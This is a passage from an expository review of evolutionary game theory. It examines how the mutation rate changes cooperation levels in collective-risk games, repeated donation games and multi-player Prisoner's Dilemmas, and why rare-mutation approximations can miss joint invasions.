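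Unbiased mutation weakens the effect of payoffs but doesn't change which action is more common. Whatever the mutation rate, players cooperate more than half the time only if $r > d$. Biased mutation, as in the work of García and Traulsen, can change which action is more common. With $\beta = 1$, a player who mutates to cooperation with probability 0.2 and to defection with probability 0.05 cooperates slightly more than half the time, although $r$ is only 3.

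Foster and colleagues rely on the gain from switching being constant. When it is not, or when individuals interact on a network, which of two strategies is more common can depend on the mutation rate. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) studies a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma on networks and finds three patterns in finite populations. As mutations become more frequent, the level of cooperation can fall towards one half from above, rise towards it from below, or start above one half, fall below it and then rise again. In the third pattern, selection favours cooperation only at low mutation rates. In large populations, the level of cooperation only rises or only falls as mutations become more frequent.

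### A collective risk and players who adapt

In a collective-risk game, a group must reach a shared target to avoid a possible loss, as in preventing dangerous climate change. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, added a third, adaptive strategy to this game. Each of six players has an endowment of 1 and can contribute 0.1. If fewer than three contribute, everyone loses the rest of their endowment with probability $\rho$, which varies randomly between 0 and 1 from game to game. Adaptive players pay a fee to learn $\rho$ and contribute only if $\rho$ is at least as high as their tolerance threshold.

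Mixed groups are important in this game. A group of two unconditional cooperators, three defectors and one adaptive player with a threshold of 0.2 reaches its target exactly when the adaptive player contributes, so it fails only when the risk is low. In this group, defectors earn 0.98 on average, cooperators 0.88, and the adaptive player 0.90 minus the fee. If a fourth defector replaces the adaptive player, the group always misses the target, and defectors earn only 0.5 on average.

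Cooperators and defectors can also coexist without adaptive players. In a large population, they earn the same payoff when about 20% or 63% of players cooperate, and the second mixture is stable. The embedded chain can mislead in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues solved the full chain for 60 individuals, which has 1,891 states. Most of their results use a mutation rate of 1/60, about four times $1/(N\ln N)$. They report that their main findings are the same with and without mutation. A higher fee makes adaptive players rarer. This reduces cooperation when their threshold is low, because they then mostly contribute, and increases it when the threshold is high. A higher threshold reduces cooperation.

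Their case without mutation starts with 20 individuals of each type and ends when one strategy has taken over. All three types therefore meet in the same groups from the beginning, unlike in the embedded chain. The agreement shows that the trends do not depend on mutants continually arriving, but it does not test a two-strategy analysis. Selection is also fairly weak. The average payoffs of cooperators and defectors never differ by more than 0.1, so with a selection intensity of 0.5, an individual copies the more successful of these two types with a probability of at most 0.512.

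With a threshold of 0.2, cooperation rises steadily as mutations become more frequent and is always higher than in a population of only cooperators and defectors. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, it first rises and then falls, and is always lower than in that population.

Part of this difference would appear even without selection. If everyone picks one of the three strategies at random, a third of the population always contributes, a third never does, and the adaptive third contributes in 80%, 40% or 20% of games, depending on the threshold. Average cooperation is then 60%, 47% or 40%, compared with 50% when there are only two strategies. At high mutation rates, adaptive players with a low threshold therefore raise cooperation because random choice produces so many of them.

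## Do the results hold in repeated games, where strategies react to past moves?

Most of the games so far last one round, so players can respond to defectors only by fining them or staying out. When the same people meet repeatedly, they can also respond by withdrawing their own cooperation, which biologists call direct reciprocity. The standard model is the repeated donation game. In each round, both players can pay a cost $c$, between 0 and 1, to give the other a benefit of 1.

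### Why researchers assumed rare mutations

Repetition increases the number of strategies. In a two-player game, a memory-one strategy specifies the probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes of the previous round. If these probabilities can only be 0 or 1, there are 16 strategies, and a memory of two rounds raises this to 65,536. If they can take any value, there are infinitely many. In a group of ten, a memory-one strategy needs a probability for each combination of the player's own last move and the number of co-players who cooperated, which gives about a million strategies even if all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

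Many of these strategies behave identically when they meet. Two strategies that are never the first to defect will cooperate with each other in every round, even if they would treat a defector differently. They are therefore neutral to each other, which makes indirect invasions possible.

Repeated games allow many strategies, and researchers adopted the rare-mutation method because it avoids tracking every mix of them. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) describes a version for infinitely many strategies. It starts with any resident strategy and draws a random mutant, which takes the resident's place with a probability equal to the mutant's fixation probability. After many repetitions, averaging over all residents gives the population's cooperation rate.

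Rare mutations also make payoffs in group games easier to calculate. Finding the long-run payoffs in a repeated game means following the players' actions from round to round, and $n$ players have $2^n$ combinations of actions. When mutations are rare, a group rarely contains more than two strategies, and with two it is enough to count how many users of each strategy cooperate. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) used this in *State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games* to reduce the 1,024 combinations for ten players to at most 60. Their simulation of ten-player games then took seven hours, where the usual method would have taken at least two weeks. The reduction is smaller when the group contains more strategies.

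### Cycles and the cost threshold

Baek and colleagues first applied the method to always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat, and the opposite of tit-for-tat, which cooperates only after the partner has defected. In a population of 100 defectors, a single tit-for-tat player takes over with probability 0.013, slightly more than a neutral mutant. Tit-for-tat players who defect by mistake start long rounds of retaliation with each other, so unconditional cooperators replace them. Defectors then replace the cooperators, and the cycle starts again. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) cites Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) among earlier studies of such cycles.

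The population spends 62% of its time in the defector state because that state is the hardest to leave. Tit-for-tat players have an advantage among defectors only once there are two of them, whereas a single mutant is enough for each of the other steps.

With all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, the result depends on the cost of cooperation, $c$. When $c$ is low, the most common strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last action if it went well and otherwise switches. A defector who meets this strategy receives the benefit of 1 every other round, or 1/2 on average, while the residents earn $1 - c$ from one another. Defectors can therefore invade once $c$ exceeds 1/2. In one example from Baek and colleagues with a cost above 1/2, always defect has a share of 27% and win-stay, lose-shift has 8%.

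### Two mutants at once

Even in a two-player game, considering mutants one at a time can miss an invasion. Boyd and Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that no pure strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is evolutionarily stable if different mutants can be present together, as Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak recount in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023).

Take a game of ten rounds in which cooperation costs 1 and gives the partner 3. Everyone plays tit-for-tat and earns 20 per game. Now consider two mutants:

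- "Tit-for-two-tats" defects only after two defections in a row. Among tit-for-tat players it always cooperates and also earns 20, so it is neutral.
- "Suspicious tit-for-tat" defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Against tit-for-tat it starts an endless alternation in which both players earn 10, so selection removes it.

In a tit-for-tat population, neither suspicious players nor tit-for-two-tats players have an advantage on their own. But tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against a suspicious player's first defection, so both cooperate from the second round on. Tit-for-two-tats earns 17 from this encounter, while tit-for-tat earns 10 against the same opponent. As long as mutation keeps producing a few suspicious players, tit-for-two-tats earns more than tit-for-tat. If mutations are rare, the two mutants never meet, and tit-for-two-tats can spread only by drift.

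Boyd and Lorberbaum's result applies equally to cooperative and uncooperative residents, so it doesn't predict whether more frequent mutation helps cooperation.

### Simulations with frequent mutations

Tkadlec and colleagues tested this in populations of 100 and 200, mostly with a selection intensity of $\beta = 10$. In their main model, a strategy consists of the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected. Each individual plays the repeated donation game with everyone else. Everyone then either adopts a random strategy, with probability $u$, or considers imitating another individual under the Fermi rule. Each simulation ran for at least a billion updates.

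When mutations are rare and the cost exceeds half the benefit, there is little cooperation, as in earlier studies. At a mutation rate of $u = 0.01$, cooperation is common even when the cost exceeds half the benefit. In the population of 100, cooperation is most common at mutation rates between 0.01 and 0.03, and the best rate depends on the cost.

At a mutation rate of $u = 1$, the cooperation rate is exactly one half. As $u$ decreases, cooperation first falls towards zero because selection favours defectors. At about $u = 0.1$ it rises steeply, to nearly 1 in some cases, and at around $u = 0.0001$ it is low again.

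The results are similar for memory-one strategies, with the best mutation rates between 0.03 and 0.05, and for the 65,536 deterministic strategies with a memory of two rounds. Cooperation can also increase, although usually by less, if individuals sometimes play a random strategy without passing it on.

The students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn switched at random even more often. Their $u$ was about 0.5, a rate at which mutation reduces cooperation in these simulations. But their behaviour became less random over time, so they may have been moving towards the favourable range.

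### Why the third strategy matters

To explain the effect, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the model to three strategies. One of them is generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the partner has cooperated and cooperates with probability $g$ after a defection. The others are always defect and always cooperate. For a cost of 0.7 and $g = 0.1$, the average payoffs per round are:

| Payoff of | against always defect | against generous tit-for-tat | against always cooperate |
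|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | −0.07 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always cooperate | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When always defect and generous tit-for-tat are the only strategies, generous players in a large population earn more than defectors once they make up more than 26% of it. A single generous player is unlikely to take over a population of defectors, but a single defector is much less likely to take over a generous population. The embedded chain therefore predicts almost complete cooperation. Tkadlec and colleagues show that for large populations this happens whenever $g$ is below $(1-c)/(1+c)$, which is 0.18 here. As mutation becomes more frequent, the cooperation rate moves in only one direction, so the two-strategy model has neither the dip nor the peak.

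Adding unconditional cooperators reverses the prediction for rare mutations. They earn the same payoff as generous tit-for-tat players, so a single one takes over a population of 100 with probability 1/100, and defectors then replace them almost every time. According to the fixation formula, a generous player takes over a population of 100 defectors with a probability of about 1 in 220,000. The population therefore defects more than 99.9% of the time. Tkadlec and colleagues prove that in large populations cooperation disappears for every cost between 0 and 1 and every $g$ between 0 and 1. Unconditional cooperators determine this outcome even though they are almost absent, as loners are in the game with punishment.

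With all three strategies, more frequent mutation restores cooperation. In the population of 100, the results are:

| Mutation rate $u$ | What happens |
|---|---|
| below about 0.004 | almost everyone defects almost all the time |
| about 0.025 to 0.06 | mostly generous players, cooperation rate about 0.9 |
| 1 | equal shares of all three, cooperation rate 0.57 |

Mutation helps the population leave defection because it keeps producing generous players. At $u = 0.04$, for example, a mostly defecting population contains about four generous players at any time, so generosity needs less luck to spread than it would from a single mutant.

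Mutation also protects cooperation, because it keeps producing defectors. Defectors exploit unconditional cooperators but mostly cannot exploit generous players, so generous players earn more than unconditional cooperators by 0.63 times the share of defectors. This small advantage counteracts the drift. Without it, the share of unconditional cooperators can rise above 22%, at which point defectors earn more than everyone else. Setting the average change in a large population to zero, as in the previous section but with the Fermi rule, gives a stable mixture of 85% generous players, 12% unconditional cooperators and 3% defectors at $u = 0.04$. At $u = 0.001$, a cooperative population of 100 usually contains no defectors, so generous players have no advantage to counteract the drift.

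As a check, Tkadlec and colleagues replaced always cooperate with a second copy of always defect. Although this doubled the supply of defectors, cooperation was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates.

This is a two-player game, so the embedded chain includes every payoff. It fails at higher mutation rates because two strategies that are neutral to each other are no longer neutral when a third is present.

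### Larger populations

Nowak extended this work to 289 repeated two-player games. They include versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the snowdrift game, the stag hunt (in which each player does best by doing the same as the other) and the harmony game (in which cooperating is always better). In some of these games, two players earn the most by taking turns defecting.

To simulate larger populations, Nowak let each individual choose one random partner per generation instead of playing with everyone. Computing time then grows only in proportion to population size, which made populations of up to 100,000 feasible. With 1,000 individuals, $u = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10$, strategies with a memory of two rounds reached the maximum possible payoff in all 289 games. With 100 individuals, payoffs stayed low in many games.

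The result depends on several conditions:

- **Mutation.** For 1,000 individuals, $\beta = 100$ and a cost of 0.95, the population was in a highly cooperative state more than 90% of the time if $u$ was between about 0.0003 and 0.04. Lower rates produced too few strategies that could end a period of defection, and higher rates overwhelmed selection.
- **Selection.** Cooperation declines if selection is very weak or very strong. With extremely strong selection, the population rarely escapes from defection by chance.
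- **Kinds of mutants.** In the standard setting, each probability in a new strategy is close to 0 in a third of cases, close to 1 in another third, and random otherwise. If mutants are drawn uniformly instead, many games stay below the maximum payoff.
- **Memory.** Memory-one strategies are sufficient for all the games except some snowdrift games.

The snowdrift games in which the population falls short of the maximum payoff are among those in which taking turns is best. Players can alternate every round, or one can keep cooperating while the other keeps defecting until they eventually swap. Random memory-one strategies tend to lead to the second pattern. Its efficient version is usually unstable and is replaced by less efficient versions, which strategies that alternate every round then can't invade. If the population starts with strategies that alternate every round, it achieves the maximum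 payoff in these games too.

Cooperation lasts longer in larger populations. In a population of 100, more frequent mutation shortens cooperative periods. In a population of 1,000, these periods are longest at a mutation rate of $u \approx 0.0003$, where they last about 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as when mutations are very rare. Periods of defection last about 100,000 generations when mutations are rare, but only a few hundred at $u \approx 0.005$. With 10,000 individuals, cooperation remains high up to a cost of 0.997 and collapses at 0.998.

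Both Nowak's study and that of Tkadlec and colleagues are about two-player games.

### Does the mechanism extend to groups?

Defectors produced by mutation affect more players in groups than in pairs. If 3% of a large population are defectors, a player in a two-player game meets one 3% of the time. In groups of five, a player has at least one defector among the co-players 11% of the time, and in groups of ten, 24%. Selection therefore acts more strongly on the difference between conditional and unconditional cooperators. But conditional cooperators also stop cooperating more often in groups where most members cooperate. The net effect depends on the strategies and the payoffs.

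Eriksson and Lindgren, in *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a repeated game with mutation rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$. Each player has a trigger level $k$ and cooperates as long as at least $k$ others do. A player with level 0 always cooperates, and one whose level equals the group size always defects. Everyone except those who always defect cooperates in the first round. Players then stop if too few others cooperate to meet their trigger level, which can lead others to stop, until no one else does. The game lasts so long that only the final state counts.

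In each round, a player's payoff is an average over pairs. Each player earns 1 if everyone cooperates and $P$, a number between 0 and 1, if everyone defects. But the repeated game is not additive, because players react to the whole group. Suppose a level-2 player is in a group with two level-3 players and one unconditional defector. The level-3 players see only two other cooperators and stop cooperating, and the level-2 player then stops too. If $P = 0.5$, everyone then earns 0.5. The level-2 player earns 1 with three level-3 players and 0.5 with three defectors, so an additive game would give it 0.83 in the mixed group.

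If mutations are very rare, the typical outcome is a stable mixture of unconditional defectors and one type of conditional cooperator. For groups of four with $P = 0.2$ and a payoff of 1.2 for a lone defector among cooperators, the mixture is 36% conditional cooperators with level 1 and 64% defectors, and the average payoff is 0.41. In larger groups, the average payoff approaches $P$, so cooperation almost disappears.

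The mixture is fragile near $P = 1/3$. When players with level 1 are rare in this example, their advantage over defectors is proportional to $1 - 3P$. Selection near $P = 1/3$ is therefore so weak that even infrequent mutations arrive before the population has settled. In this range, Eriksson and Lindgren found high cooperation, either steady or in long cycles. The range of $P$ with high cooperation widened as they increased the mutation rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ in groups of six. In groups of three, the results at $10^{-7}$ matched the prediction for rare mutations, but in larger groups they differed significantly from it even at this rate.

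Larger groups had more such ranges, so increasing the group size raised cooperation for some payoffs and lowered it for others. Cooperation also depended on the initial population. In groups of four, a population that started with level 3 players cooperated for many payoffs for which a population that started with defectors did not. The model assumes a very large population, so it leaves out drift, and its players never make mistakes. It therefore confirms that mutation can promote cooperation in repeated group games, but not that the mechanism found by Tkadlec and colleagues is responsible.

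### Group studies with rare mutations or none

In *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012) used the replicator equation without mutation to try to explain an experiment in which some people mostly cooperated, others mostly defected, and many were "moody" conditional cooperators. A moody player is more likely to cooperate after cooperating, especially if many others also cooperated.

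In two-player games with payoffs from the experiment and similar behaviour, the three types can form a stable mixture of 11% cooperators, 39% defectors and 50% conditional cooperators, but defection by everyone is also stable. Stable mixtures also exist in groups of three, and in groups of four for a very narrow range of behaviour. Grujić and colleagues found none in groups of five and proved that none exists in infinitely large groups. In infinitely large groups, one player's cooperation has no influence on the others, so mostly cooperating always yields a lower payoff than mostly defecting. Players in the experiment had eight neighbours, so the model doesn't explain why the three types coexisted there. The embedded chain would also leave out the mixtures that do exist in small groups.

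In *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) examined how group size, population size and memory affect the probability that a randomly drawn cooperative strategy resists every possible uncooperative mutant under strong selection. This probability falls as groups grow, but it remains above zero if the population is large enough. Longer memory raises it when groups are small. In their simulations, long memories tend to evolve in small groups and then promote cooperation. They assumed that mutants are rare and tested them one at a time, so their measure cannot detect the joint invasions that Boyd and Lorberbaum described.

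Chen and colleagues also assumed rare mutations when they studied repeated public goods games with 2, 5 and 10 players in a population of 100. Raising the return on contributions increased cooperation much more in small groups than in large ones. In all three group sizes, players tended to cooperate if the others had all made the same choice in the previous round and to defect if the others had been divided.

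This resembles the "all-or-none" strategy, which cooperates only after a round in which all players acted alike. In 2014, Pinheiro and colleagues found that it was the most common strategy in repeated public goods games. But in Chen and colleagues' simulations, the average strategy was closer to a generous kind of "zero-determinant" strategy, which ties a player's long-run payoff to the co-players' payoffs by a fixed linear formula. Chen and colleagues do not explain this difference. The mutation rate is probably not the reason, since Pinheiro and colleagues also assumed rare mutations.
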